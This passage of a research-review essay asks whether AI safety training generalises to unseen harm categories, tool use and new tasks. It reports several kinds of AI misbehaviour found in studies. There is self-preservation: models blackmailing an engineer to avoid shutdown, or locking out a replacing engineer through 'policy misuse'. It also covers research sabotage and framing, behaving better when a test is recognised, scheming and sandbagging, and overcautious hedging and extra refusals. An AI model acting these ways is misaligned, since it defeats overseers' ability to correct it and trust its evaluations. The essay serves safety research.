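If reasons help models generalise, a spec that explains its rules should work better than one that only lists them. Li and colleagues tested this with three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the last divided each rule into many more specific ones. The two longer specs were the same length, and all three used the same amount of training data, so neither length nor amount of data can explain a difference in results between the spec with reasons and the spec with added rules.

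Both longer specs reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. Li and colleagues also looked at a particular failure that they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For instance, a model told to protect company data might decide that this requires locking out the engineer who is about to replace it. The rates of policy misuse were:

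| Model | Bare rules | Added subrules | Added reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

A model that has learned the purpose of a rule should be less likely to apply it in ways that defeat that purpose, and the results are consistent with this. They do not show that giving reasons is better in general, because more detailed rules also helped and the comparison covered only one kind of scenario. Still, the comparison is a rare direct test of whether explaining a rule changes how a model applies it in an unfamiliar situation.

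A category split could compare bare rules, detailed rules and reasons in the same way, by testing on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests from the withheld category. If adding reasons reduced harmful answers without increasing refusals of the harmless requests, it would be much less likely that the model had merely become more cautious.

### Asking models about their ethics

Del Pinal and colleagues asked their models directly about ethics to see whether the models' principles differed. A model that has learned the reasons in its constitution should answer ethical questions differently from one trained on a different constitution, even if both refuse the same requests.

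The test used 360 statements from an existing collection, and each model was asked whether it would say them. Three groups of 100 concern duty-based ethics, utilitarianism (the view that the right act brings about the most happiness or welfare) and virtue ethics. The remaining 60 concern deference to authority. In about half of each group, the answer that fits the outlook is to disagree, so a model can't score well by agreeing with everything. A language model judged whether each answer agreed with the outlook, disagreed with it or was ambiguous.

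None of the fine-tuning data contained questions like these. The table shows how often the models trained only on harassment agreed with each outlook:

| Outlook | Source | Deontological | Consequentialist | Virtue | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based ethics | 63% | 96% | 32% | 65% | 79% |
| Utilitarianism | 61% | 35% | 84% | 47% | 60% |
| Virtue ethics | 93% | 89% | 76% | 95% | 89% |
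| Deference to authority | 57% | 53% | 38% | 47% | 68% |

Agreement with duty-based ethics rose by 33 points in the deontological model and fell by 31 in the consequentialist one, although both had the same starting point and trained on the same 500 harassment prompts. Sampling error can't explain this, since the rise alone is about six standard errors. If all the constitutions had merely produced a generic good assistant, these two models should have given similar answers.

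The separation was weaker after training on illegal acts, with the consequentialist model agreeing with utilitarianism 75% of the time and the subordinate model 72%. Agreement with virtue ethics is uninformative under either kind of training, because the source model already agreed 93% of the time.

The subordinate constitution gave the weakest results. After training on harassment, agreement with deference to authority rose from 57% to 68%, an increase of seven statements out of 60, or only about 1.3 standard errors. The broad subordinate model agreed with deference just 33% of the time, less than the source model, and disagreed 5% of the time. Most of its other answers were ambiguous, which Del Pinal and colleagues interpret as excessive hedging. They would expect a deferential model to disagree rarely, but this model also disagreed with almost nothing on the other three outlooks, so its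 low disagreement on deference is weak evidence of a deferential character.

### How the ethics test was scored

The headline scores for this test use a method that Del Pinal and colleagues themselves call naive. Each model gets up to four points for how highly its intended outlook ranks among its own four agreement rates, and up to four for how it ranks against the other models on that outlook:

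| Constitution | Broad model | Narrow models |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The lowest possible score is 2 and random rankings would average 5, so the subordinate models scored no better than chance. A top score can also mean very little, because ranks don't reflect where the model started. The broad virtue model scored 8 out of 8, although its agreement with virtue ethics fell from 93% to 90% during training.

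A second measure in the paper accounts for a model's starting point by taking the change in agreement with its intended outlook and subtracting the average change for the other three outlooks. For the consequentialist model trained on harassment, agreement with utilitarianism rose by 23 points while agreement with the others fell by an average of 22.1, giving a score of 45.1. Averaged over the two kinds of narrow training, the deontological constitution scored 37.5 and the consequentialist one 33.9, while the subordinate and virtue constitutions scored only 3.7 and 3.4.

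This measure can also be misleading. The broad subordinate model's agreement with deference fell by 23.3 points, but the model still scored 16.7 because its agreement with everything else fell further. The agreement rates are easier to interpret than either summary.

The judge's scoring adds some uncertainty. In the published examples, the consequentialist and deontological models both endorsed a statement about perfecting one's character, each for a reason from its own theory. The judge counted only the deontological answer as agreement with virtue ethics. If it often scored answers this way, some of the consequentialist model's lower agreement with virtue ethics comes from the scoring.

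### From stated principles to decisions

The views a model expresses may not be the reasons for its behaviour. The training answers are full of ethical vocabulary, such as "inviolable dignity". A model that had learned to use such phrases would endorse statements about duty, but it might still decline chemical requests because they sound dangerous. The ethics test is good evidence that narrow training changed the models' expressed views in the intended direction, at least for two of the four constitutions, but much weaker evidence that those views caused the refusals in the withheld categories.

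Requests on which the principles disagree would give better evidence. Suppose misinformation is the withheld category, and a user wants help writing a post falsely saying that her sister has moved abroad, so that the sister's violent former partner will stop looking for her. The consequentialist constitution favours helping because the lie could prevent serious harm, but the virtue constitution's article on truth counts against it. If the consequentialist model usually helped with such posts and the virtue model usually declined, while both refused to write propaganda and helped to debunk it, the most natural explanation would be that they were applying different principles.

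## How different from training is a withheld category?

Withholding a category changes what the harmful requests are about. Test requests can also differ from the training data in language, format, conversation length, the model's instructions, the tools it can use, and whether the harm is stated or has to be discovered. A model may handle one of these changes and fail on another. The examples below take a short English request for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation and change one thing at a time.

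| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Category | The user asks for a news story falsely claiming that an election was rigged |
| Language | The user makes the original request in Portuguese |
| Format | The user asks for a scene in a play where one character explains the plan to another |
| Length | The request follows thirty messages of ordinary complaints about the office |
| Instructions | A system prompt tells the model to play a ruthless office politician |
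| Tools | The user tells an assistant with access to company email to send out the rumour |
| Discovery | The user asks the assistant to send a file to all staff, and the file contains a false accusation |

A held-out category test usually covers only the first row. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by telling their models to act as a careless medical adviser. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the beneficial-behaviour model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Instructions to act as a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the beneficial-behaviour model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. However, it had trained on health conversations, so the pressure was new to it but the subject was not, the reverse of a withheld category.

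Several differences together can also raise the rate of harmful answers by more than the separate tests suggest. In the invented experiment, the narrow model gave harmful answers to 5% of new requests in trained category A and 25% in withheld category B. Suppose giving it tools raises the rate on A to 10%. The rate on B with tools would be 30% if the two effects added up, but it could be 60%, because a model that only just recognises the harm in a B request might stop recognising it during a long task. Seven differences, each present or absent, give 128 combinations, so researchers have to choose to test the ones most likely to matter in use.

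### Languages and encodings missing from safety training

An early OpenAI experiment withheld languages and encodings instead of harm categories. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) introduced the method that Li and colleagues later used as a baseline. They gave a helpful-only model each prompt with OpenAI's safety rules for that kind of request, and had it reason about the rules before answering. They then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it would learn to recall the rules itself. In a second stage, they trained it with reinforcement learning, using scores from a judge model that was given the rules.

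For the generalisation test, they trained a version of o1-mini, a small reasoning model, after removing all safety examples that were encoded or in a language other than English. They compared it with a model trained on all the safety data and one with no safety training. These are the shares of harmful test prompts that each model handled correctly:

| Safety training | Encoded prompts | Prompts in other languages |
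|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 44% |
| English only, nothing encoded | 97% | 69% |
| All the data | 95% | 68% |

The second model serves as the narrow model and the third as the broad one. If we use the untrained model as the source model, the transfer ratios are 32/30 and 25/24, both close to 1. The missing examples made no measurable difference. But both safety-trained models failed on almost a third of the prompts in other languages, so the ratio can be 1 even when the failure rate is high.

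Pretraining and the parts of fine-tuning that were not about safety still exposed the filtered model to other languages and encodings, which probably explains much of its success. A reasoning model can first translate or decode a request, turning it into a familiar request in a familiar category. In one example published by Guan and colleagues, o1 decodes a message before checking it against the rules. This step would not help with a withheld category, since translating a request for disinformation does not make it a request about harassment. The experiment is good evidence of transfer across languages and encodings, but it did not withhold any kind of harm.

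### From conversations to tools

Safety training carried over less well to tool use. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. They argue that in the tool-use setting, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

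The researchers then compared training data that closely resembled the test with data that did not. The test combined scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time. In the similar data, an AI agent had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, much as in the test. In the dissimilar data, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice.

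The quality of the example answers varied too. For the similar data, the researchers first kept ordinary answers in which the agent behaved well. They then generated better ones by adding instructions about openness and respect for rules to the prompt, which they removed before training. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each draft answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. The rates of harmful action after training were roughly:

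| Training data | Before improving the answers | After improving the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in a dilemma like the test (about 30 million tokens) | 15% | 3% |
| User asking for advice (3 million tokens) | 19% | 1% |

Improving the answers made far more difference than making the training examples resemble the test. About 10,000 examples of an agent doing the right thing in nearly the same situation reduced harmful actions by only seven points. The improved answers explained more fully why an action was wrong, which fits Anthropic's finding in Model Spec Midtraining that stating the reasons behind examples affects how a model generalises. But this doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the rewriting could have improved the advice in other ways.

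Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. These two released models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even so, a model can have a low rate on a test that resembles its training data and still misbehave in other situations.

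Some of the difference between chat and tool use may be superficial. In another experiment, the researchers kept the harmful requests in their reinforcement learning data unchanged, but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the requests. The model's improvement on the agent tests was slightly but significantly faster. The model may have learned to associate safe behaviour partly with prompts that looked like chat. If so, adding a list of irrelevant tools was enough to weaken that association.

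### Why safe behaviour may be harder to extend

Better training data may not solve the whole problem. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that the right action can change more sharply from one task to the next when an agent has to be safe as well as effective. They measure this with a Lipschitz constant. If *f* gives the correct behaviour for each task, its Lipschitz constant *L* is the largest value of

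|*f*(*s*) − *f*(*t*)| / |*s* − *t*|

over all pairs of different tasks *s* and *t*. For a new task at distance *d* from the nearest training task, the correct behaviour can differ from the behaviour already learned by as much as *L* × *d*. The difficulty therefore depends on how steeply the right answer changes, as well as on how far the new task is from training. XSTest has an extreme case, where changing "a Python process" to "a person" in a question about killing barely changes the wording but reverses the right answer.

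Their proof concerns a simple control problem, in which a controller steers a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and the controller's action. The task specifies which deviations from the target state matter most. A safe controller also has to perform as well as possible under the worst disturbance of a limited total size. Under some technical conditions, the proof shows that

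*L*(safe) ≥ *c* × *L*(unsafe), where *c* = *α*³ / [‖*A*‖(2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖)].

*A* describes how the system evolves on its own, *B* how the controller's actions affect it, and *R* the cost of acting. The bars denote a matrix's size, and *α*, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of the three matrices coincide. In one set of simulations, *α* was 0.9, ‖*B*‖ was 0.5 and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ was 1, so *c* was 0.243/‖*A*‖. When ‖*A*‖ is 0.05, the safe constant must be at least 4.9 times the unsafe one. When ‖*A*‖ is 0.35, *c* is only 0.69, so the theorem no longer guarantees that safety is harder. In the simulations, however, the estimated constant was consistently higher with safety than without it.

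The same pattern appeared when a neural network learned to fly a simulated drone by imitating a teacher. With a teacher that ignored safety, the imitation error rose from under 1 on familiar destinations to about 25 on new ones. It rose from under 1 to about 145 with a teacher that avoided dangerous regions, and to about 194 with one that prepared for sudden forces.

Slutzky and colleagues then tested a language model on 30 tasks in software for managing customer records, such as creating an account with a given name, phone number and state. They picked 24 tasks at random for training and used the other six for testing. GPT-5.2 demonstrated the tasks, once with seven safety rules in its prompt and once without. One rule was to warn the user before saving personal information, and another was to warn before entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits. A version of Llama 3.2 with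 one billion parameters learned to imitate each set of demonstrations. It never saw the rules, so it had to infer them from what the teacher did. These are the shares of actions on which it differed from its teacher:

| Teacher | New examples of trained tasks | New tasks | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored safety | 15.77% | 16.93% | 1.16 |
| Followed the safety rules | 16.48% | 25.94% | 9.46 |

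Ordinary record-keeping carried over to new tasks with hardly any loss, but the safe version did not. The number of actions each teacher demonstrated gives a rough idea of how much safe behaviour was lost. The safe teacher took 2,673 and the other teacher 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra steps required by the rules. If both students did equally well on everything else, the safe student failed to match about 22% of these extra steps on trained tasks and 91% on new ones.

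That estimate probably exaggerates the danger, because an action counted as correct only if its text matched the teacher's exactly. A sensible warning in different words would count as an error. The researchers' software can automatically check whether an agent followed each rule, and those checks would give a figure closer to a harmful-response rate.

The new tasks were fairly close to the training tasks by the standards of a category split. All 30 tasks involved creating or updating one of five kinds of record, and the random split would usually have left examples of each kind in training. 24 tasks may also have been too few for a small model to learn from. But the contrast with the refusals that Del Pinal and colleagues studied makes sense under the Lipschitz argument. A refusal can be much the same whatever the request, whereas a warning about a phone number has to come at the right step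 and concern the right field. Successful transfer of refusals therefore gives little reason to expect an agent to do unfamiliar work safely.

The student's lack of access to the rules may also matter. Guan and colleagues trained their model to recall written rules and reason about them, while this one was trained only on the resulting actions. Repeating the experiment with explanations in the demonstrations would show how much of the loss came from the difficulty of inferring the rules.

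### Measuring distance before seeing the result

Jagadeesh and colleagues hypothesise that alignment may be "relatively low-dimensional", with a few tendencies governing many kinds of behaviour. They treat any hidden overlap between their evaluations and the trained traits as part of this hypothesis. On that view, the gains outside medicine from health-only training are expected.

The hypothesis that training transfers when the training and test material share a feature is reasonable, but it can easily become circular. If researchers decide whether the material shares a feature by looking at whether the training transferred, no result can count against the hypothesis. They therefore need to estimate how far apart the training and test material are before they see how well the training transfers.

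The simplest measure compares the prompts themselves. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are usually close together. A researcher can then measure the distance from each withheld prompt to the nearest training prompt. This takes little compute and is good at finding paraphrases, but it mostly measures subject matter. It would probably place the two questions about killing close together, even though their right answers are opposite.

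Another measure uses the source model's internal activity, much like the distance term in the formula that Wang and colleagues borrowed from domain adaptation. It can show whether the model already treats requests for disinformation as similar to requests for harassment. Researchers have to take this measurement before safety training, because a short distance afterwards could be a result of transfer between the categories rather than a reason to expect it.

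People could also judge the distance between categories by listing the reasons why helping with each request would be wrong, without knowing how any model had answered. The researcher would then count the reasons two categories share. For example, a rumour about a co-worker and a fake election story both deceive people, but only the rumour targets one person. Counting shared reasons comes closest to measuring what a principle would have to cover, though the judges may well disagree about the reasons.

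A fourth option is to use scores from other models. If models that do well on one test usually do well on another, the two tests probably depend on something in common. Jagadeesh and colleagues correlated scores on their test of beneficial traits with scores on their other alignment evaluations. The average correlation was only 0.25, but the correlation was 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy and 0.84 with DeceptionBench, a public test of deception. By this measure, DeceptionBench is close to the training traits, so an improvement on it is weaker evidence of distant transfer than an equal improvement on an uncorrelated evaluation.

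These correlations are imprecise because they rest on few models, and they partly reflect general ability. They could still help test the hypothesis that a few shared tendencies explain the transfer. If it is correct, the gains from training should be largest on the evaluations that correlate most with the trained traits. Equal gains at every level of correlation would suggest that the training works in some other way, or that the correlations are a poor measure of distance.

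A researcher running a category split could apply the same idea to individual prompts. Some requests in withheld category B might closely resemble the training data, while others might not. If the narrow model's harmful-response rate rises steeply with distance from the training data, its training probably taught it something that applies only to similar prompts, since the rise should be less steep for a model that had learned a principle. The broad model has to answer the same prompts for comparison, because the distant ones may be harder.

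### When a model recognises the test

The test prompts may also be unlike real requests. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, may behave better in a test than it would in use. This is a particular danger for a held-out category test because benchmark prompts on different subjects often share a style. A model that declined everything that looked like a benchmark would appear to transfer perfectly to the withheld category. Comparing it with the broad model would not reveal the problem, since both could pass for the same reason.

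The evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues drew from real use of OpenAI's products are a partial check. The beneficial-behaviour model beat the baseline about as often on these evaluations (14 of 16) as on the others (30 of 37). But its average advantage was only 3.6 points on these, compared with about 11.5 points on the others (calculated from the published totals).

A developer could check whether recognising tests explains the difference by adding typical signs of a test, such as an invented company and an unusually neat dilemma, to real requests. If these signs increased the beneficial-behaviour model's advantage, recognition would be the likely cause.

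The researchers accept that their results do not rule out evaluation awareness. They claim only that the improvement extends beyond artificial prompts. Real traffic also rarely contains the situations that worry developers most, such as an agent discovering a plan to replace it. Researchers have to invent these, which makes them easier for a model to recognise as tests.

Some of the most relevant tests come from a September 2025 scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a model may pursue unwanted goals or underperform on purpose while appearing aligned. They used its tests of scheming and deceptive tool use, but good scores don't show whether a model behaved well because it was honest or because it suspected a test. The beneficial-behaviour model also refused more often than the baseline on both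 tests, which makes its better scores harder to interpret.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) might make the model better at recognising evaluations. Examples that only superficially resemble honeypots could have the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate could therefore mean that it learned narrowly not to blackmail, that it got better at recognising such tests, or both. Kutasov and colleagues themselves call this kind of training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

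A developer could check this for a withheld category by pairing benchmark prompts with real users' requests for the same kind of help. Suppose the source model gave harmful answers to 80% of both, while the narrow model gave them to 10% of the benchmark prompts and 40% of the real requests. The benchmark alone would then suggest that safety training had removed seven-eighths of the harmful answers, although it had removed only half of them on real requests.
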